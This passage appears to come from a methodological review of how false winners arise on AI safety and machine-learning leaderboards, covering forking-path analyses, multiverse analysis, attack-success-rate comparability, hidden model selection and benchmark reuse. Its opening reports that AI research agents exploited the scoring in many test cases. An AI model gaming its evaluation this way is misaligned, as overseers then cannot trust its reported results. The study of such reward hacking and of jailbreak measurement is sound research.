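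They also report a safety benefit. The original agent exploited the scoring in 55% of 38 test cases, the final agent in 32%, and an agent built by people in 39%. The final agent's improvement over the original is about nine cases, which would be statistically significant on its own if the cases were independent. Its advantage over the human-built agent is about three cases, which could easily be chance.

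Testing each winner once on fresh data limits this problem. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) let six agents make 100 attempts at each of 18 research tasks, including some on privacy and fairness. The benchmark software chose each agent's best version using one dataset and scored it once on another. The average gap between the two scores ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, while the agents' average improvements ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. These gaps include cases where the second score was higher, so they measure instability as well as inflation.

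A simple agent that kept any helpful change scored 0.192, almost the same as the most complex agent's 0.193. None of the six agents chose at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much any search strategy adds over chance. The scoring also counts results below the starting point as zero, so an agent whose changes had no real effect could still average slightly above zero through luck.

### What a placebo arm would look like

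Random search and best-of-N don't measure luck alone, because some of their ideas may work. A placebo arm would consist of methods that can't work for the intended reason but go through the same training and evaluation. Chen and colleagues compared their winners with untrained models and human ideas, and they describe no placebo arm. One could be added to a study like theirs as follows:

1. Resubmit the untrained model many times as a frozen control.
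2. Train the model on ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the failure, using the same time and amount of data as the real methods. This shows whether training of any kind changes the score.
3. Make randomised copies of the leading methods. If a method trains on pairs of good and bad answers, toss a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as good.
4. Put every placebo through the same capability check, and keep the results off the leaderboard so that they don't mislead the agents.
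5. Compare the best real method with the expected best of an equal number of placebos.
6. Send the best placebo to the held-out benchmark and the audit, where its apparent gain should disappear.

Researchers should report how many labels are unchanged in each randomised copy, as a measure of how much of the original information it keeps, just as they should for sign-randomised steering directions. If the best placebo still looks safer in the final step, its scores may come from a side effect of training, such as shorter answers or more refusals.

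Training and evaluation take up to about an hour per method, so 150 placebos would need up to about 150 GPU hours for each failure. A smaller version could run 30 placebos and use the spread of their scores to estimate the best score out of 150, but this would be less reliable because the estimate depends on rare high scores that 30 placebos might not include.

Researchers could also measure how much feedback helps the search by giving a second team of agents scores that belong to other methods. This team would make just as many attempts but learn nothing useful from the leaderboard. Researchers could then score its methods correctly to see how well agents do without useful feedback, and compare the results with those of the normal search.

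## How do choices made during the analysis add hidden comparisons?

If researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data, a method is more likely to appear best by chance, even if they run only one analysis. A table therefore involves more comparisons than the number of methods it lists. Researchers also chose the judge, the prompts, the averaging rule and many smaller settings, and other reasonable choices might have put a different method first.

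### One test that stands for many

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of arriving at a p-value:

- The researcher has only one possible test and runs it.
- The researcher could run several tests and picks one before seeing the data.
- The researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is often called fishing.

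Gelman and Loken think that fishing is rare but that researchers commonly run a single test whose choice depended on the data. When critics raise the problem of multiple comparisons, researchers tend to hear an accusation of fishing and reply that they ran only one test. Running one test doesn't remove the problem, because a p-value describes what would happen across all the datasets that chance could have produced. If the researchers would have tested something else on some of those datasets, their procedure finds "significant" results more often than the p-value implies.

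"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans when they are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can argue that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and what to do with independents. One hypothesis can therefore be tested in many ways, and almost any pattern would seem to confirm it.

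Gelman and Loken also discuss a published study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth. When the researchers applied their Danish attitude scale to American students, the effect was not significant. It became significant after they dropped two questions whose answers fitted poorly with the rest. Poor fit is a respectable reason to drop questions, but the researchers might not have looked for such a reason if the full scale had given a significant result.

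In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, an economics student asks whether forking paths are just multiple testing. The effect on false positives is similar, but the researcher never runs the other tests, so there is no list of results to correct for. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is small when real differences are large and measurements are precise. The guard model mentioned earlier, which cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, should win under almost any sensible analysis.

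### Twelve possible winners

In the running example, 24 equally good defences are tested on 100 harmful prompts. Suppose 80 of the prompts are about hacking and 20 are about fraud. The researchers can use any of three judges. They can include all the prompts or only the 50 that most often get past the undefended model. They can give equal weight to every prompt or to each of the two topics. These choices allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, and each could have a different winner.

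The weighting alone can reverse the order of two defences, as these attack success rates show:

| | Hacking prompts | Fraud prompts | Equal weight per prompt | Equal weight per topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 12 of 80 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18% | 22.5% |
| Defence B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 19% | 17.5% |

Now suppose the researchers invented one of the 24 defences. If they fix the analysis in advance, their defence has a 1 in 24 chance of coming first, or about 4%. If the twelve analyses were independent, its chance of coming first in at least one would be 1 − (23/24)^12, or 40%. The real figure is lower because all twelve use the same answers. If they were equivalent to four independent analyses, the chance would be 16%.

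The researchers don't have to run all twelve analyses to gain from this. If their defence comes third, they may read through its answers, notice that the judge has misclassified some refusals, and switch to a better judge. The correction may be justified, but they would have had less reason to check the judge if their defence had come first, and nobody checks whether similar errors lowered the scores of the other 23 defences.

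### Reporting every reasonable analysis

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that the same raw data can produce several datasets, because researchers can exclude, transform and code observations in different ways. Their example, a claimed effect of fertility on women's religious and political attitudes, shows that relying on one processed dataset can mislead. They propose running all the reasonable analyses and reporting all the results.

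A multiverse analysis of the 24 defences would list the winner under each of the twelve analyses. If one defence won eleven times, its lead would depend little on these choices. If five defences won two or three times each, there would be no clear winner. These shares of wins are not probabilities, since the analyses overlap and some may be sounder than others. A multiverse analysis also can't remove the luck in the answers themselves, so a defence that happened to give unusually safe answers could win all twelve.

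In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied this approach to AI safety. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. He listed 29 choices that could affect the results, then varied three in a main set of 18 analyses and nine in an exploratory set of 384.

One scaffold divides each question into parts and gives them to separate calls of the model. It lowered safety scores by 7.3 percentage points on average, and the effect was significant in all 18 main analyses. In another scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. Its main result was a small but significant fall of 0.8 points, yet 74% of the exploratory analyses showed a significant improvement. Someone who ran only one analysis of this second scaffold could have reported either a fall or an improvement in good faith.

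Researchers have to judge which analyses count as reasonable. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) observes that they can usually defend their choices but rarely derive them from a strong theory. Padding a multiverse with poor analyses can make a solid result look fragile, while omitting an important choice can hide a result's fragility.

### Small datasets and ordinary settings

Safety scores already have wide error bars with the usual 100 to 500 harmful prompts, yet researchers often test on only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Researchers often say little or nothing about how they selected a subset, so readers can't tell whether the selection came before any results.

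Choosing a subset increases the noise and adds comparisons. A dataset of 500 prompts splits into five separate sets of 100. If 24 defences are equally good, a given team's defence has a 19% chance of coming first on at least one of the five sets, compared with 4% on a set chosen in advance.

Settings that seem technical can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues measured one attack against one model while varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter for unusable text and the model's numerical precision. They consider every version a best effort that a researcher might make. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. If researchers took an undefended rate of 85% from one paper and tested a useless defence with the settings that give 71%, the defence would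 seem to cut the rate by 14 percentage points.

The choice of judge has effects of a similar size. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the judges' measured success rates varied by attack and by model, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Because the gap was uneven, switching judges can change the ranking. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

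They also present the case for small tests. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so larger datasets would shut out many academic groups and slow everyone else. Fifty prompts are enough to show a very large effect. In tests of general knowledge, 100 carefully selected questions gave a good approximation of the score on more than 15,000. Machine learning has also progressed quickly despite noisy benchmarks.

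These arguments work better for showing that a method has a large effect than for ranking two dozen similar methods. Small, inconsistent subsets also create extra work for later researchers, who must rerun every earlier method on their own subset to make a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues suggest that new datasets include a small fixed subset for development, with the full set required for headline claims.

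### When attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates can differ because researchers counted success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the observed rates must measure those quantities accurately. The unequal error rates of the judge described earlier violate the accuracy condition.

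One published comparison, which has been cited as an example of incoherence, reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for its rival. The researchers generated 392 answers per prompt for the first method and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one, but generated only one answer per prompt for the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore can't show which method works better.

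The same problem affects defences. Suppose each answer from a defended model has a 2% chance of being harmful. The attack success rate is 2% if researchers generate one answer per prompt, and about 64% if they generate 50 and count the attack as successful when any of them is harmful. Both figures are legitimate, since some attackers can try again and others can't, but a table that mixes them will rank the defences by how successes were counted.

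Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much extra attempts raise the success rate when one success is enough. An earlier survey had reported a success rate of 31% for undisguised requests to one model, with one answer each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues also made 50 attempts at each undisguised request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The comparison is approximate because they used a different judge and sampled answers more randomly, but extra attempts may explain much of the attack method's apparent advantage.

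The choice of prompts can break the second condition. The same survey's "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed its ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Researchers could reasonably drop just those two prompts or all nine that weren't clear violations, which adds another choice to the analysis.

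Shared names hide many of these differences. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and how they define their metrics. For attack success, some benchmarks count every successful attack, some count distinct strategies, some grade severity, and others measure how much a defence reduces vulnerability. A "safety score" may mean that a model leaked no forbidden information, or it may be a weighted average of medical risks. These examples show that such clashes exist across the field, but Solanke doesn't count how often they occur.

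Conversely, several names can refer to nearly the same measurement. One benchmark in the catalogue uses the same pairs of test cases to score safety, helpfulness and the two combined. Researchers who can choose which score to headline have three chances to report a win, much like those who choose among fairness metrics.

### Multiple choice or free text

Many safety benchmarks ask multiple-choice questions, though people usually talk to models in free text. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both formats. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-text ones, so the differences below combine the effects of format and scoring method.

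| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Free text raised all three safety scores but lowered the general knowledge score, so the judge wasn't lenient on every benchmark. It could still have been lenient on some, because each had its own grading instructions.

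The format also changed which model led on sycophancy. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%. In free text, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. With only 70 questions, either 15-point lead could be partly due to chance, but the 30-point swing between formats is about 2.6 standard errors. Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Opus, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

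Scoring details can create effects of this size by themselves. A bug in the program that extracted answers produced a false 48-point gap on one test before Gringras found it by reading individual answers. He also calculated that identifying refusals by keyword, a common shortcut, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

Careful institutions have the same problem. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier account of his study, describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same maths test and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted the answers and how long they allowed the answers to be. The earlier account also put the format gap on the social bias test at 16.2 points, compared with 4.8 in the later paper.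 The free-text score was 99.2% in both, so only the multiple-choice score changed.

### A reversal that wasn't luck

A choice of analysis can also change which method wins for reasons unrelated to chance. The clearest example comes from business forecasting, not AI safety. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares methods for predicting monthly sales on an online marketplace. The company's existing method takes the figure from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth.

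This method came second of 19 when they scored forecasts of the company's total sales, and no rival was significantly better. On the same data and forecast dates, it came 17th of the same 19 when they scored forecasts for individual customers instead. The full comparison for individual customers included six more methods, and there it came 23rd of 25.

Total sales are easy to predict because the ups and downs in individual customers' spending largely cancel out. The total typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Most of the method's fall in rank had already happened when Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into just five groups.

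More data would not settle which ranking is right. The method came exactly 23rd in 1,992 of 2,000 redraws of the set of customers. One ranking suits a finance department that plans around the total, and the other suits staff who manage individual accounts. A safety table is ambiguous in the same way if one defence has the best average over all prompts and another does better on most individual topics.

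The reversal also appeared in public sales data from Walmart, where a similar method ranked first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. It was weaker in Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already smooth. The method again fell from first to last, but only one of its six rivals was significantly better. The strength of the reversal therefore depends on the data, and these results don't show how often safety rankings reverse.

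### Mapping the forks when AI agents do the analysis

The agents that searched for alignment methods in the previous section had little control over the scoring, because a separate evaluator applied the same tests to every method. Agents that write the analysis themselves can try far more analysis choices than a human team. They can also produce hundreds of analyses with little effort, which makes it easy to publish a favourable one, just as a developer can test many private variants of a model and release only the best score.

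*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a system that maps these choices after an analysis is finished. It applies the system to 223 analyses, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In the original human study, 29 teams analysed the same data and reached odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means equal odds of a red card for players with darker and lighter skin.

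ForkSCOPE uses language models to build the map in stages:

1. It marks the lines of each program that make an analytic decision and links them to the written report.
2. It merges decisions that do the same thing in different words into a single option.
3. It groups options into a fork if one competent analyst couldn't use both in the same analysis. Two ways of handling missing skin-tone ratings would be an example.
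4. It displays the forks, with links to the code, so that people can check and correct them.

The map had 317 forks with 777 options, but most forks appeared in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options is above 1.5. The effective number measures how much the analyses disagree at a fork. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses choosing each option, so an even split between two options gives 2 and a 90% to 10% split gives 1.2. Seventeen forks were pivotal.

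Reading only the written reports recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Around 7% to 9% of decisions appeared only in the code, although this estimate roughly doubled when a different language model did the reading. Lists drawn up in advance also miss many decisions. The list used in the agent study had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often. Readers therefore have a much better chance of finding these choices when a safety team publishes its evaluation code than when it publishes only a description.

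The choice of standard error method had the strongest link to whether an analysis declared the effect supported. This is only a correlation, because the agents chose their own combinations of options. Some had also been told to look for support for the hypothesis.

The map depends on judgement. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping of options into forks on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. Rare forks caused most of this variation. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one complete build appeared again in a second. Mapping the 223 analyses cost $804, or less than $4 each.

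## How often is the leader of a leaderboard really the best?

When the top scores are close, a leaderboard's leader is often not the best system, although it is usually better than systems far below it. Direct estimates of how often this happens come from general machine learning and medical imaging, not from AI safety.

Suppose one of the 24 defences in the running example has a true attack success rate of 16%, while the other 23 stay at 20%. If their errors are independent, the better defence comes first in only about one in five tables based on 100 prompts, and in about half of those based on 400.

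### An estimate for language models

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) estimated how often the reported winner is truly the best. It used data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models. When it resampled the prompts, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. The usual 95% confidence intervals don't account for picking the top score, so they don't imply a 95% chance that the winner is the best.

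The paper also calculated sets of models that contain the best one with at least 95% confidence. These sets held 8 to 35 models, and the data could not rule out any model in a set as the best.

A low success rate doesn't show how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. If several models are almost equally good, the winner usually won't be the best, but someone who picks it loses very little. The error matters more when a paper presents the winner's lead as evidence that a new technique works.

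### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined claims of superior performance in 347 papers from a 2023 conference. Of these, 126 covered classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 covered segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumour. More than 80% put the best result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. The typical lead was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

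For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top method was no better than the runner-up. The estimate depends on the size of the lead, the size of the test set and how often the two methods succeed on the same images. Papers rarely report this overlap, so the researchers used typical values from other datasets. Higher and lower values gave similar results.

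| Probability that the claim is false | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

As a rough estimate from the table, the expected share of false claims is between about 19% and 38% for classification, and between 9% and 23% for segmentation. These ranges follow because, in this kind of calculation, a method that scored higher has at most a 50% chance of being no better. The 86% figure for classification is higher because it also counts papers whose claims are probably true, such as one with a 6% risk of a false claim.

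The true shares could be higher, because the calculation treats the top two methods as if researchers had picked them in advance and leaves out any extra tuning the new method received. They could also be lower, because the calculation leaves out other reasons to expect a new method to work.

Segmentation claims did better despite the smaller test sets because a segmentation score averages over many pixels, while a classification is either right or wrong. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting a lead of 0.01 would take at least 4,000 images for classification and about 620 for segmentation.

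A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds this variation to the same calculation. It assumes that retraining a method with new random seeds makes its score vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a 1-point lead between single runs has about a 24% chance of being false even on an unlimited test set. The paper concludes that a convincing lead would have to exceed 3 points.

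The figure of 1 point is a rough middle value from studies that found 0.2 to 2.4 points. Those studies used small test sets, so the figure may be too high for large ones. Researchers can reduce this noise by training each method several times and comparing the averages.

### The 27 private variants

A leaderboard can also hide how many versions of a model its developer tried. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of the votes between them.

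*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect of luck, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

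LMArena, which runs the site, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent with ordinary noise. This is correct, but ordinary noise gives an advantage to developers who can try repeatedly. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical, independently scored copies should score more than 20 points too high.

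LMArena estimates a smaller inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because more votes reduce the standard error. LMArena also says that the inflation fades as new visitors vote on the released model, and that private testing helps developers find variants that are really better. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

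Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains from private testing, but LMArena objects that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The test with identical copies doesn't rely on that assumption.

### How many hidden tries can a lead bear?

Most benchmarks reuse a fixed set of questions, so no new votes arrive to correct a lucky score. Outsiders also don't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026) therefore calculates how many variants would be enough to make a published lead unconvincing.

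They assume that a developer privately scored k variants and published the best, and they compare its score with that of one fixed rival. If no variant is truly better than the rival, luck has the most room when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival. Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error, and let r be the correlation between the variants' leads. The probability that luck produces a lead of at least z is

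p = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is the luck that all the variants share, and it follows a standard normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. Given H, the variants are independent, so the formula has the same form as the one for at least one false positive.

The largest k for which p stays at or below 5% is the maximum number of tries at which the lead is still statistically significant. This limit depends on how similar the variants are, which outsiders can't observe, so Yang and Chen calculate it for a range of correlations and plot the results as a curve. The relevant correlation is between the least similar pair of variants, because one unusual variant can provide an extra chance of a lucky score even if the others are nearly identical.

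The next table uses Meta's 27 variants as a reference. With a single planned comparison, a lead of 1.64 standard errors would be enough. The last column applies to the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which led its rival by 2.61 standard errors.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed after 27 tries, in standard errors | Independent tries with the same effect | Tries the top model's lead can bear |
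| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 30 |

So 27 variants leave as much room for luck as about 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. The last column is stricter than the others because it also allows for uncertainty in the standard error and in the top model's similarity to its rival. That lead would survive 27 tries only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. In every public family of related models that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores, at least one pair had a correlation of 0.79 or lower.

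The correlation also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and tested them on 14,042 general knowledge questions (MMLU) and 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K). When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between variants was 0.90, because most of the questions came from MMLU, where the variants made very similar errors.

If a leaderboard instead gives both tests equal weight, the maths score contributes 91% of the variance in the average, because it rests on fewer problems and is therefore noisier. The variants' errors on the maths problems had a correlation of only 0.40, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.46. Someone who assumed a correlation of 0.90 would greatly underestimate the effect of hidden tries.

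Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, to account for a test that might cover different subjects, and the correlation between the average scores rose to 0.92.

Of 394 claims that a model was better than a rival just below it on the first version of the leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support, even with no correction for hidden tries. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Two of the remaining three claims failed after a correction for 27 tries. In the third, the model was too similar to its rival for the main method to apply, but the claim still held under a simpler and stricter correction. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction in the main analysis.

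An unsupported claim may still be true. The study also doesn't show that any developer on these leaderboards privately tested 27 variants, since that number comes from Chatbot Arena. The method doesn't cover developers who use the leaderboard's scores to design their next variants.

### Evidence that rankings hold up

Developers who repeatedly adjust a model to raise its score on the same test may overfit it to that test's peculiarities. The best evidence suggests this has usually done little harm on large tests.

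*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. Kaggle divides each test into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout, but their private scores, which decide the final ranking, stay hidden until the end. If competitors had overfitted, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

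In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores generally rose together and almost matched. The organisers of the other competition confirmed a problem with how they had split the data. Among the top 10% of entries in the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed by at most about 1 percentage point. More precise statistical tests often found larger gaps than chance would produce, so mild overfitting may have occurred.

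These results are less reassuring for small safety tests. Four of the five competitions with the largest average gaps had very little test data. One had 90 public test items, another had 100 private items, a third had 209 private items, and the fourth drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers and suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting. Safety tests with 100 to 500 prompts are closer in size to the outliers.

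In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image recognition tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Later models' advantage therefore grew on the new images, when it should have shrunk if they had gained mainly by overfitting. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

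### Why reuse did so little harm

In principle, someone with no skill could score well on a hidden test by submitting many random sets of answers, keeping the ones that score above average, and combining those by majority vote. The combined answers would do no better than chance on new questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that resists this attack. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and a team's published score is 80%. If its next entry scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%. If a later entry scores 81.3%, the leaderboard rounds this to the nearest point and shows 81%.

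The published score can rise at most about 100 times in this example, however many entries the team submits, so the team learns little about the hidden answers. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the Ladder's error grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder developed only a small bias. On real entries from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the two produced very similar rankings.

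The Ladder may also explain why ordinary leaderboards have remained reliable, since researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect using it. Another explanation is that similar models make similar errors, as Mania and colleagues found. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proposes a third, that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers.

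According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), researchers commonly tune every model in a comparison on the test set, but no earlier study had isolated the effect of doing so.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) showed that protection like the Ladder's also weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. Suppose system A has error rates of 10% and 90% on two criteria, B has 40% on both, and C has 90% and 10%. A is best if only the first criterion counts, C if only the second counts, and B if both count equally. Each system is best under some weighting, so a leaderboard that reports each new best will reveal more about its hidden answers. In the worst case, the number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

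Allouah and Duchi tested an attack using data from four language model benchmarks with five to ten tasks. They submitted thousands of systems that randomly chose one of two models to answer each prompt, then combined these systems by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed an average score only when it set a new record. In the other, it showed a system's score on every task unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten all of those scores.

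The attacker's final system was a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average with the first kind of feedback and 95% with the second, richer kind. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Safety tables with many metrics give developers the richer kind of feedback.

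### How both findings can be true

A ranking can be reliable overall even if the order of neighbouring models is mostly noise. Recht and colleagues' results show both patterns for ImageNet models tested on the old images and on a new set. AlexNet, an early neural network with 56.5% accuracy on the old test, ranked 64th on both tests. The leader on the old test, with 82.9%, fell to third on the new one, and the fourth-placed model, with 82.5%, rose to first. These two models each scored 72.2% on the new images, with a margin of error of about 1 point.

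The Open LLM Leaderboard is similar. Suppose every model led the next by the median of 0.17 standard errors. Without other information, the higher-ranked of two neighbours would have about a 57% chance of being better. Models 20 places apart would differ by about 3.4 standard errors, which would raise the chance above 99.9%. Neighbours on a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close, so the 391 unsupported claims don't mean that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

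Roelofs and colleagues deliberately didn't study changes in rank. They point out that when many competitors have nearly the same score, small random differences can move them many places without any overfitting. Their study therefore supports trusting the scores on large tests, but not the exact order at the top.

### Leads that reverse from one system to another

A lead too large to be luck may still not hold everywhere. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (June 2026), Hu, Liu and Fu tested 16 methods for finding the cause of failures in software made up of many small services, using 778 failures from 11 applications or traffic scenarios. Ten methods came from published research, three were simple rules they added, and three were basic methods supplied with one of the benchmarks.

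For each pair of methods, they compared the average lead with its standard deviation across applications. The table gives two examples in percentage points.

| Comparison | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Average lead | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARO over CIRCA | 6.4 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| RCD over CausalRCA | −7.5 | 21.3 | −4.8 | 3.0 | 15.9 |

RCD has the better average but loses on two of the three applications. Among the published methods, 15 leads were larger than their spread, and 14 of those held on every application or scenario. Another eight leads were smaller than their spread, and six of those reversed on at least one application or scenario. Sampling noise could easily explain the reversals for five of the seven leads that reversed, and some scenarios had only eight failures.

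The rule is partly arithmetic, because with only three applications an average lead can hardly exceed its spread if one result clearly favours the other method. The rule also failed to predict which leads would hold on a new application. Hu and colleagues left out each application in turn, ranked the published methods on the others, and checked whether the higher of two adjacent methods also did better on the application left out. The ranking was wrong in 4 of 19 cases where the lead had exceeded its spread and in 4 of 17 where it hadn't. The spread is still useful for describing where a lead held.

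Simple methods sometimes beat all the published ones. On Sock Shop, a rule that looks for sudden jumps in the measurements found the right service in 92.8% of cases, against 84.8% for BARO, the best published method. On another benchmark, a basic correlation method that came with the data averaged 63.9%, while the best published method averaged 44.5%. These simple methods use real information about the failure, so they aren't null baselines, but leaving them out of a leaderboard makes its winner look more impressive.

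After an update to a software library, the published method CausalRCA accidentally became a null baseline. In all 30 cases that Hu and colleagues checked, it listed the possible causes in the order of the columns in its input file and gave no error message. It would still have received a score and a rank. Such faults are hard to find without the results for individual cases. Hu and colleagues could access the released materials of 21 papers in this field, and none included enough of these results to recompute all the main comparisons without rerunning the methods.

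## Which procedures guard against false winners, and what do they cost?

Researchers can guard against false winners by applying statistical corrections to a finished table or by using fresh test data after a search. Both take more prompts. In the running example, correcting for 24 defences roughly doubles the number of prompts needed to detect a real improvement, while testing every system on the same prompts can halve it.

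### Comparing two systems prompt by prompt

Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed against the undefended model and 12 succeed against the defended model. Nine attacks succeed against both, so 11 succeed only against the undefended model and three only against the defended one. The other 77 fail against both.

Only the 14 attacks with different outcomes help tell the systems apart. If the defence had no effect, each would be equally likely to favour either system, and the chance of at least 11 favouring the defence would be 2.9%. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 6%.

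*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test, a paired test, in its work on ranking 395 language models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses paired tests for close comparisons because they can reliably order systems whose confidence intervals overlap substantially.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections

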